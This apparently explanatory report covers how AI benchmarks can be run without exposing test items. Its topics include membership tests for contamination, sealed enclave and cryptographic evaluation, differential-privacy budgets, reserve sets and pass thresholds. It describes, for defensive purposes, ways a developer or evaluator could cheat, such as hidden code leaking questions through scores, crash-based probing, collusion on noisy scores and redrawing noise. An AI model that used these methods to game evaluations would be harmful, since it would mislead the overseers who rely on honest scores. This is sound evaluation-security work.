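Membership tests need no marker, because they check for signs that a model has seen a text before, such as predicting it unusually well. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried several on an 8-billion-parameter model with test items planted in its training data. They measured performance by AUC, here the probability that a test rates a random planted item as more familiar than a random item the model has never seen, so guessing would score 0.5.

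| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.56 |
| 16 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.97–1.00 |

If a model has trained on only one copy of an item, these tests can barely detect it. If familiarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.55 and a 1% false alarm rate will catch fewer than 2% of the planted items. But an evaluator mostly wants to know whether a developer trained on the test set as a whole. Under the same assumption, the average familiarity of 500 planted items would differ from that of 500 new ones by nearly three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of training.

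These figures come from a model whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Wang and colleagues found that existing detection methods can do little better than guessing on reasoning models, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a negative result as proof that a model wasn't trained on the questions.

The evaluator may be able to correct an inflated score if the developer cooperates. Wei and colleagues propose that developers add some test items to the training data a known number of times. These items show how a membership test responds to memorised text, and ten examples were enough to calibrate simple tests. The evaluator also needs to estimate the model's chance of getting each item right without memorising it. Suppose a model answers an item correctly. If there is an 80% chance that it memorised the item and a 40% chance that it would have got it right otherwise, the item counts as 0.8 ×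 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 of a correct answer instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tested such corrections on simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them memorised. Giving less weight to items that the model had probably memorised worked well when those items were typical of the test. When the memorised items were unusually hard, this method left mostly easy items and still overstated the model's ability. The correction then needed an estimate of how the model would have done on the memorised items if it had not memorised them. Making that estimate takes many more examples than calibrating a membership test.

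## Can a model be tested without its developer seeing the questions?

An evaluator can't undo exposure, but it can prevent it by keeping the questions off the developer's servers. But developers guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as closely as evaluators guard their questions. *TRUCE*, an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India, offers five ways to run a private test, which Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) sort by whom each side has to trust. The table adds a sixth, in which the developer lends its weights to the evaluator.

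| Arrangement | Who could misuse something | What the arrangement relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model and promises not to keep prompts | The developer, which receives the questions | The developer's promise |
| The evaluator runs a model with public weights | Nobody | The evaluator running the test correctly |
| The developer lends its weights under contract | The evaluator, which receives the weights | The evaluator's promise |
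| A third party runs the test | The third party, which receives both | The third party's promise |
| Both sides use sealed hardware | Nobody, unless the seal fails | The chip's manufacturer and the approved software |
| Both sides use cryptography | Nobody, unless the cryptography fails | Mathematics, and usually both sides following the protocol |

Relying on promises has gone badly. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the research papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because the researchers used services that didn't rule out training on conversations. The leaks covered about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

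If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can test it without showing the developer the questions, but the leading developers don't release their weights and rarely lend them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

Governments can act as the third party. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a voluntary programme in which some participants submit datasets and others submit models. Developers still have to hand over their models, which NIST runs on hidden data in an isolated environment. The programme is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

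### How a sealed test works

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Through a process called remote attestation, the chip can also prove to outsiders which software it has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask and colleagues describe similar procedures:

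1. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. The evaluator and the developer agree on the test software, and one of them starts an enclave with it. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
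3. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. Each side sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the public key and that number, which shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one.
5. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. It can calculate the expected hashes by building the software from its source code.
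6. If everything matches, the developer sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions and answer key.
7. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model, marks the answers and releases the score.
8. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The signed report includes the public key so that an impostor can't substitute its own key and collect the weights. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat a properly built system.

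The procedure works best if both sides can read all the software, but the code that runs a commercial model may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues would let the developer hide parts of that code, as long as those parts use only functions on an approved list. The list would include basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere. A program would check the hidden code against the list, so the evaluator could be confident that the code can't access the network, even without knowing what it computes.

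### The score still leaves the enclave

Sealed testing in an enclave protects the test items while the model runs, but the reported score can still reveal information about them, so it needs added noise to provide differential privacy.

The developer's hidden code could leak a question through the score. For example, it could read the first letter of question 1, answer 15 easy questions correctly if the letter is A, 30 if it is B, and so on, and get the rest wrong. The developer could then work out the letter from the score, even though the code never used the network. At one letter per submission, a 300-character question would take 300 submissions. On a 1,000-item test at ε = 1, the usual Laplace noise has a scale of one correct answer, which is far too little to hide steps of 15.

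The approved software can prevent this by restoring the model to its original state before each item. Attestation lets the evaluator check that the software running in the enclave does so.

### The cost of sealed hardware

Rajore and colleagues timed three language models on NVIDIA H100 chips. They compared an ordinary run by a trusted third party with a run in an enclave and a run using EzPC, a cryptographic system.

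| Model | Ordinary run, per item | Enclave, per item | Cryptography, per item | Data exchanged with cryptography, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 75,711 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |

The enclave slowed Llama 2, the largest of the three, by about 1%. Each timing is an average over only ten samples, so such small differences are imprecise.

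Newer measurements also find that confidential computing slows models only slightly if engineers configure the software well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested NVIDIA's B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and about 3% on eight. With standard software, the loss could reach 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they measured its speed but not its security.

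Much of the avoidable loss comes from the encrypted channel that carries instructions to the graphics chip, which adds about 12 microseconds to the time it takes to send each instruction. In a simulation of a model generating text, sending the instructions one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without encryption. Recording them in advance and launching them as a single batch cut the slowdown to 4%.

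Testing several developers' models adds another delay, because the enclave has to decrypt each model's weights as it loads them. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped models on one H100 and found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential computing. An evaluator can avoid most of this delay by running all of one model's test items before loading the next model.

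Enclaves without a graphics chip are much more expensive to use. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an Amazon enclave with only ordinary processors. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same processors cost $2.61 without the enclave, while a graphics chip running the uncompressed model cost $0.12.

### The cost of cryptography

Cryptographic testing removes the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. With homomorphic encryption, the developer's computer can process an encrypted question without decrypting it and return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator can read. With secure multi-party computation, each side splits each of its secret numbers into random-looking shares, such as 7 into 52 and −45, and gives one share to the other side. The two computers then calculate on the shares and exchange messages until they can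 reconstruct the result.

*CryptoGen* (2026) explains that many systems combine homomorphic encryption, which suits the large matrix multiplications in a language model, with multi-party computation, which is better at steps such as comparing two numbers. Switching between them and exchanging messages takes time. In the *TRUCE* experiment, the computers exchanged about 39 GB for each item they gave Llama 2. The whole test of 5,153 items would take almost 18 hours, compared with less than five minutes in an enclave.

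Those times are for samples of only 100 tokens, and models that reason at length before answering need far more computation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, reports that a system called PUMA took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half days. Most experiments still use models about the size of BERT, which is tiny by current standards.

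In the most efficient systems, the cryptographic guarantee applies only if both sides follow the protocol. EzPC requires the developer to reveal its model's architecture, though not the weights.

### Sealed tests that have taken place

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on the first trial between an AI company and a government institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a private model and private test questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes on a joint call, including 71 seconds to move the data, run the model and return the results.

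In 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenMined and several partners ran the first sealed tests of a proprietary model on another organisation's private questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025 that fits on one H100 chip. There were two evaluators:

- AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI companies, used prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The set belongs to AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts asked for help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other harms.
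- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the responses themselves, so more than a score left the enclave. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a small amount of quantitative data. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned from the trial that two organisations can carry out such a test, but not how safe the model is.

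Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that AVERI couldn't inspect or check against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system from its source code.

The arrangement protects well against accidents, since the prompts never enter Google's ordinary logs. It protects much less well against a developer that sets out to cheat, because the developer controls part of the system meant to stop it. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled those parts.

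Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle in the 2026 trial than computing overhead. They cite NVIDIA's estimate that the overhead is less than 5% and don't report their own measurement. Their next step is to connect many chips securely, which they would need for models with trillions of parameters.

### Attacks on the hardware

Schnabl and colleagues list several known kinds of attack on enclaves. Some interfere with the processor or make it treat two memory addresses as the same one. Others use side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. For example, an observer who can time the model on each item may learn which questions are longer.

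NVIDIA disables precise timers and performance tracing in its chips' confidential mode to reduce such leaks. With larger models, the timing of messages between chips may also reveal something about the model.

Running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers would make the result more credible, since an attacker would have to falsify the output of every enclave. But each enclave would hold a copy of the questions and the weights, and Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave could leak them.

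### Web searches and outside graders

An enclave can't stop questions from leaking through web searches, so a sealed test has to limit the model to offline tools. That rules out testing how well a model researches a topic on the live web.

Grading can also reveal the questions to a developer. Software can easily mark a multiple-choice answer, but evaluators often use another language model to mark free text. If they call that model through an API, its developer receives the question and the answer. That developer may also be one of the companies whose models are being tested.

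The evaluator can avoid this by running a grader with public weights inside the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that runs four language models in an H100 enclave, where Qwen3-8B supervises the other three. Its makers chose a supervisor from a different company to avoid bias. But a small grader may not be good enough for difficult questions, and a larger one uses memory that the tested model may need. AVERI used human graders instead, which required Google to let outsiders read its model's responses.

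### Checking questions that nobody can see

A sealed test can have bad questions even if its scoring is secure, so Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor check a random sample. If all 100 sampled questions are sound, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the test set is sound. A test set below that threshold would pass the check with a probability of at most about 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

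Much smaller samples can detect serious problems. Epoch AI had to correct 42% of FrontierMath problems. If the same share of a test set were faulty, a random sample of ten items would include at least one faulty item 99.6% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the fault, which can be hard in advanced mathematics. Requiring a perfect sample may be too strict, since a test set with only 2% faulty items would fail a 100-item check 87% of the time.

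A dishonest evaluator could show the auditor good items and use different ones in the test. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose that the evaluator publish a cryptographic commitment to each item before the auditor chooses a sample. A commitment hides the item and prevents the evaluator from changing it later. The auditor opens the commitments for the sampled items, and the enclave later checks that the test uses the committed items. The auditor sees the sampled questions, so the evaluator has to trust the auditor with them.

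### Whether customers get the tested model

A developer could submit one model for testing and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave publish a signed record containing the test result and hashes of the model and the test. The developer would then serve customers from another enclave, which would not start if its model's hash didn't match the record. Each answer would come with a signed link to the test result.

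This requires the developer to run its commercial service in enclaves. The hash changes if the developer alters even one weight, so every update needs a new test. Standing instructions and safety filters can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the signed record must cover them too.

Developers may also sell a compressed version of a model because it is cheaper to run. An enclave can do the compression and sign a record linking the two versions, but the record doesn't prove that they behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Part of the gap arose because the two set-ups could process different amounts of text at once. An evaluator that wants its score to apply to what customers use should therefore test the compressed version.

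## What would a complete scheme for several developers look like?

Sealed hardware keeps test items off developers' servers, but the evaluator still has to decide how many scores to release and how long to keep using the same items. Suppose it has 5,000 items, each marked right or wrong, and five developers each want ten scores. The evaluator wants to protect every item at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, however many scores it releases.

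Goldberg and colleagues describe the nearest precedent, a server that scores outsiders' fraud detectors under differential privacy. It can release a single score, a full leaderboard or only the best detector. Competing AI developers may want to hide the results of unreleased models, so the evaluator should start with private reports and let developers choose whether to publish them.

### What each developer may learn

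The evaluator should assume that all five developers will show one another their reports, because it can't reliably detect such sharing. Each developer may learn its own models' scores, and everyone may know the subjects the test covers and the scoring rules. Nobody should learn much about any single test item, even by combining all 50 reports.

The evaluator scores each model separately and adds fresh noise to each score, so the scheme satisfies joint differential privacy for the submissions with ε = 0.

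### How the tests run

Models from all five developers must run in a sealed enclave, one item at a time, with no access to the web. If the evaluator tests even one model through its developer's API, that developer receives the questions and can pass them on. An evaluator that can seal only four of the tests should therefore use separate items for the fifth developer.

The software should also count a crash on an item as a wrong answer and carry on. Otherwise, a developer could build a model that crashes on a certain question and learn from an error message that the question is in the test set, despite the noise in the score. A slow run could reveal the same thing, so the evaluator should release reports on fixed dates.

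*ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, would allow reruns only when the test software or the model's provider fails, and never because of a low score. Under a privacy budget, leaving a rerun uncounted is safe only if the failure was unrelated to the test items. Otherwise, the rerun should count as another report.

### Fifty reports from one budget

Each developer gets ten reports and can't use anyone else's. Under the usual formula for Gaussian noise, the noise added to each score has a standard deviation of 5.35 × √50/5,000, or about 0.76 percentage points. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the sampling error is about 0.65 points. The combined error is √(0.76² + 0.65²), or about 1.0 points, so a 95% margin is about 2 points either way.

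Planning for collusion adds little to the total error. If each developer instead had a separate budget of ε = 1, the noise would fall to 0.34 points and the total error to 0.73.

When a developer compares two of its own models, both scores contain noise. Suppose that on 10% of the items, exactly one of the models is right. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.2 points, so a difference of less than about 2.3 points could easily be chance.

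These figures assume ordinary development. If all five developers worked together and used 49 of the reports for a majority-vote attack on yes-or-no questions, they could inflate the last score by about 1.5 points, or by about 2.2 points with exact scores.

### What a report contains

A report contains only one accuracy figure and its margin of error, with no sample questions or list of right and wrong answers. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents on electrical engineering tasks, similarly allows only summaries of whole runs for its hidden cases, because a model's solution or its marks on a single case can disclose the answer. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents that operate a computer's screen protect private data, also reports only totals for its private set. Its evaluators keep a record of each run for audits, including the model version, the submission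 time and the number of retries.

### When to retire items

The evaluator retires the whole set after the fiftieth report, when the budget runs out. It retires items earlier if their text reaches a developer's machines, and it removes any item that turns out to be faulty.

Correcting old scores for a faulty item can weaken privacy. Epstein (2026) found one out-of-date answer key in *AusClinBench*, a test of Australian clinical rules, and rescored the stored answers of 28 models. Under a privacy budget, 28 corrected scores with fresh noise would count as 28 more reports. Reusing the old noise would be worse, because the change in a model's score after dropping an item depends on how many items the model got right. With enough decimal places, anyone could subtract one score from the other and work out the exact result.

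The evaluator can set aside a few of the 50 reports for serious corrections. For minor corrections, it can leave old scores unchanged and fix the item from the next report onwards.

### Noise compared with fresh items

The evaluator could avoid adding noise by dividing its 5,000 items into 50 batches of 100 and using a new batch for each report. Exact scores would then do no harm, because no batch would be reused. But the sampling error on 100 items is 4.6 points, more than four times the total error of the noisy scores. To be as accurate as those scores, each batch would need about 2,100 items, for a total of roughly 106,000.

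Using fresh items works better if the developers submit in rounds. All five hand in their models, the evaluator tests them on the same 500 new items, and nobody gets a score until every test is finished. Ten rounds use up the 5,000 items, and each score has a sampling error of 2.0 points. That is still twice the error of the noisy scores, and developers have to wait for each other.

The comparison changes once a developer has received the questions. If the next version of its model has memorised the answers to 30% of them and the model's true accuracy is 70%, its expected score is 79%, and noise of 0.76 points does not correct that inflation.

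| Design | Typical error, items unexposed | Expected inflation if the next model memorises 30% of the items used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 reused items with noise | 1.0 points | 9 points |
| 500 fresh items per round | 2.0 points | None |
| 100 fresh items per report | 4.6 points | None |

At a true accuracy of 70%, reusing exposed items becomes less accurate than using 100 fresh ones when the model has memorised about 15% of the exposed items. The evaluator usually can't tell whether a model has memorised that many. It can calculate a valid margin of error for a score from 100 fresh items, but the margin it calculates for an inflated score will be wrong. Adding noise is therefore the better choice until the items are exposed. After that, only fresh items prevent memorisation from inflating later scores.

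Fresh items also cost money. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* creates them automatically by changing the numerical details of public cases, such as the weather data or the location of a fault. The operator keeps the random seed secret, but anyone can read how the program works. This approach suits engineering problems whose answers software can check. But the new cases have the same structure as the public ones, so a developer can train on the general method.

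### A test set with a reserve

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by reusing most of its items and holding some back. *NitiBench+*, the test of Thai law, has 1,670 cases. It uses 500 hidden cases for its leaderboard, publishes 498 for validation and keeps 672 in reserve to replace the hidden set if it leaks.

The hidden and public parts are closely matched. Across 13 open models, scores on the two differed by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale and never by more than 0.16. If a new model does much better on the public cases, it has probably trained on them. To detect training on the hidden cases, the evaluator would instead have to compare scores on the hidden set with scores on the reserve.

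*NitiBench+*, however, ran 13 models on all 1,670 cases and used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to grade the answers, so the graders received the reserve's questions and official answers too. If the hidden set leaked to one of those companies, the reserve might not be a clean replacement for testing that company's models.

*NitiBench+* is also too small for a strict privacy budget. It reports 99 overall scores (33 models under three sets of conditions). One case can change a score by about 0.02 points, so protecting each case at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would require adding noise of about 1.1 points to each score, while the five best models are within 0.25 points of each other.

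With 5,000 items, the evaluator can keep some in reserve. Suppose it uses 4,000 for the 50 regular reports and seals the other 1,000. The noise in each regular score rises to 0.95 points and the total error to 1.2. At the end, the evaluator runs each developer's final model once on the reserved items. These scores have a sampling error of 1.45 points, but the evaluator can publish them without added noise because it will never use those items again.

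The final test also provides a check on the regular scores. If the evaluator picked the reserve at random, a model should score about equally well on the reserve and regular items. The standard error of the gap is about 1.9 points, so a regular score at least 3.7 points above the reserve score would be good evidence of memorisation or overfitting. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would show a gap of that size, on average, if it had memorised about 12% of the regular items.

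The evaluator can also use the reserve to continue the test if the regular items become exposed. If that happens after five of the ten rounds, the evaluator can divide the reserve into five batches of 200 and finish the programme with a sampling error of 3.2 points per score, but this leaves no items for a final check.

The reserve is useful only if nobody sends it to an outside company, even for grading. *ARC Prize 2025* reported results on its fully private tasks only once, after the contest closed. Teams had to publish their solutions before receiving those scores.

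### Developers want to know what went wrong

A developer can't tell from a single number how to improve its model. The best remedy is a public practice set from the same source as the hidden items, like the one in *NitiBench+*, which includes the court's verdict and reasoning for each case. Developers can study every mistake on the practice set without using any of the hidden set's privacy budget. Once a developer trains on the practice items, its model's scores on them are no longer a fair measure, but the items can still show what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

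The evaluator can also release a few coarse breakdowns of the hidden results. Suppose the 5,000 items cover four subjects with 1,250 items each, and every developer replaces one of its ten overall scores with a breakdown by subject. If the evaluator uses half its total ρ on the five breakdowns, each subject score has about 1.4 points of noise and 1.3 points of sampling error. The noise in the other 45 overall scores rises from 0.76 to 1.0 points. With 20 subjects of 250 items each, the noise in a subject score would be 6.8 points, too much to be useful.

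Some contests give much more detailed feedback. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents in which organisers withheld the questions but gave participants feedback by category. It presents this as a way to help them improve without leaking information about the questions. Withholding the questions protects their wording, but exact category scores can still leak information about the answers, which the attacks by Allouah and Duchi exploited.

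### Scores near a pass mark

If a regulator or customer requires a score of 70%, added noise can make passing seem like a matter of luck. Sampling error already makes it partly a matter of luck, because a different set of questions would have given a different score. The table shows how often a model that deserves to pass would fail, using a bell-curve approximation.

| True accuracy | 5,000 items, exact score | 5,000 items, noisy score | 100 fresh items, exact score |
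|---|---|---|---|
| 70.5% | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| 71% | 6% | 16% | 41% |
| 72% | 0.1% | 2% | 33% |
| 75% | Almost never | Almost never | 12% |

Noise matters most for models within about 2 points of the pass mark. Models just below the mark would wrongly pass at nearly the same rate as models just above it would wrongly fail. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 69% would pass about 16% of the time.

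Retries make this much worse. If the best of ten scores counted, a developer could submit the same 69% model ten times and have about a 58% chance of passing. The evaluator should therefore make each developer choose which submission will count before seeing its score. *ClawProBench* similarly recommends deciding in advance whether to use a model's best, average or latest result.

Epstein doesn't force a verdict on close cases. A model passes if its whole 95% interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the rule calls for more items. With 5,000 items and noise, a model would pass with a score of about 72% or above and fail with a score of about 68% or below. A model with true accuracy just below the threshold would pass only about 2.5% of the time. But many good models would get no verdict. A model with a true accuracy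 of 71% would get no verdict about 83% of the time. Even with exact scores, the test would need about 8,000 items to give such a model a 50% chance of passing.

*AusClinBench* shows that a small test may not settle whether a model meets a threshold. It has 142 items, of which 137 count towards the main score. The best model got 92.7% right, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein first set the threshold at 90%, then raised it to 95% after seeing an earlier round of results, because an error rate of one in ten seemed too high for clinical rules. The best model's interval includes both thresholds, so the verdict is the same either way. On a larger test, moving the threshold could have changed the verdict, which is a good reason to fix it in advance.

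### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't repeat a hidden test while it is in use, but they can check it afterwards. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an event where the questions stay sealed, developers freeze their submissions beforehand and one set of software runs every model. The organisers then have to release the materials. The paper argues that each measure is inadequate without the others. For example, even if the questions are sealed, developers who can choose how their model runs can pick the settings that raise its score.

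An evaluator that reuses items can publish a cryptographic commitment to the test set at the start, then publish the items when it retires them. Anyone can then confirm that the items match the commitment, and developers can rerun their own models and compare the results with their old reports. Until the items are published, outsiders have to rely on the published design and on auditors who see a sample of the items.

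The evaluator might also favour a client, which would be more troubling. Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation which sells consulting or access to its benchmark may shape the test to suit its customers. A dishonest evaluator could also keep redrawing the noise until it got a flattering score. Choosing the best of ten draws would raise a score by about 1.2 points on average, and the result would look normal.

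To prevent this, the approved software inside the enclave should generate the noise for each report once, from a secret seed. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the seed before receiving any model, and each developer supplies a random number that the software combines with the seed, so neither side can choose the noise. The evaluator has to keep the seed secret until the test items are retired, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the exact score. It can then reveal the seed so that developers can check the noise in their own reports.

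These checks don't cover the choice of questions, which could favour a client from the start. Rules about money can help with that. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with third-party evaluation, has proposed minimum conditions for independent testing (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). These conditions cover access to models, payments that depend on results, and when evaluators should step aside because of a conflict of interest.

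### Do private tests make scores more useful?

A secure test may still measure the wrong things. Dave and colleagues explored this in a simulated AI market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors, while the customers followed fixed rules. Each run lasted 40 simulated months and ended with 13 benchmarks in use.

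In the simulation, every model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. Each benchmark rewards some mix of these, and each group of customers needs its own mix. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs best matched the benchmark.

They then compared a market where every benchmark was public with one where every benchmark was private. Making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Those three gaps widened in all ten runs. In a simpler version that used fixed rules for every decision, the gap widened on the same three benchmarks and on a fourth.

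The clinical benchmark mostly rewards knowledge, but the benchmarks as a group put more weight on reasoning, so developers had invested more in reasoning. The simulation assumes that a private version of a test rewards a somewhat different mix of abilities from the public one. For the clinical test, this moved some of the credit from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rose even though the models were no better at meeting customers' needs.

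When the private tests rewarded the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. Each gap widened in 40 to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. The change in what the tests rewarded therefore seems to explain the result better than secrecy does.

Dave and colleagues present this as a source of hypotheses and don't use it to predict real markets. They chose the mix of abilities for each benchmark by hand and calculated satisfaction with their own formula. The choice of benchmarks also matters. In the version with fixed rules, including a test of specialist knowledge from the start stopped the clinical and legal gaps from widening. Nobody has yet tested the effect on real leaderboards.

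The simulation suggests that, as a precaution, an evaluator with 5,000 items should divide its practice, regular and reserve items at random within each subject, so that all three sets measure the same abilities. It can check this by comparing scores across the sets, as *NitiBench+* did. But if customers need something that none of the items measure, a privacy budget won't make the scores more useful.

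### What evaluators do now

No evaluator of AI models appears to publish a formal privacy budget for its hidden test set. Evaluators instead limit submissions, keep some items private, replace old tests and ask developers not to store prompts.

Submission limits are the closest substitute. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) lists three open-source platforms, CodaLab, Codabench and EvalAI, that keep test data on a server and return only a score. Organisers can limit each participant's submissions, and according to the paper, they always do in practice.

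ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to retain any data. Epstein told the service that relayed most of the *AusClinBench* questions not to let the companies running the models collect data. Three later models ran through a subscription that offered no such setting.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a combined index, gave more weight to held-out test sets in September to prevent gaming. It also added a private test of office work and dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science test that had become saturated. According to *NitiBench+*, 60% of the next version of the index, released in October, comes from tests with private test sets or held-out answers. For each test, Artificial Analysis publishes the weight, the number of questions, how often it repeats them and whether the test is private.

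An evaluator that already limits submissions could turn that limit into a formal guarantee by sealing its tests and adding noise to the scores.
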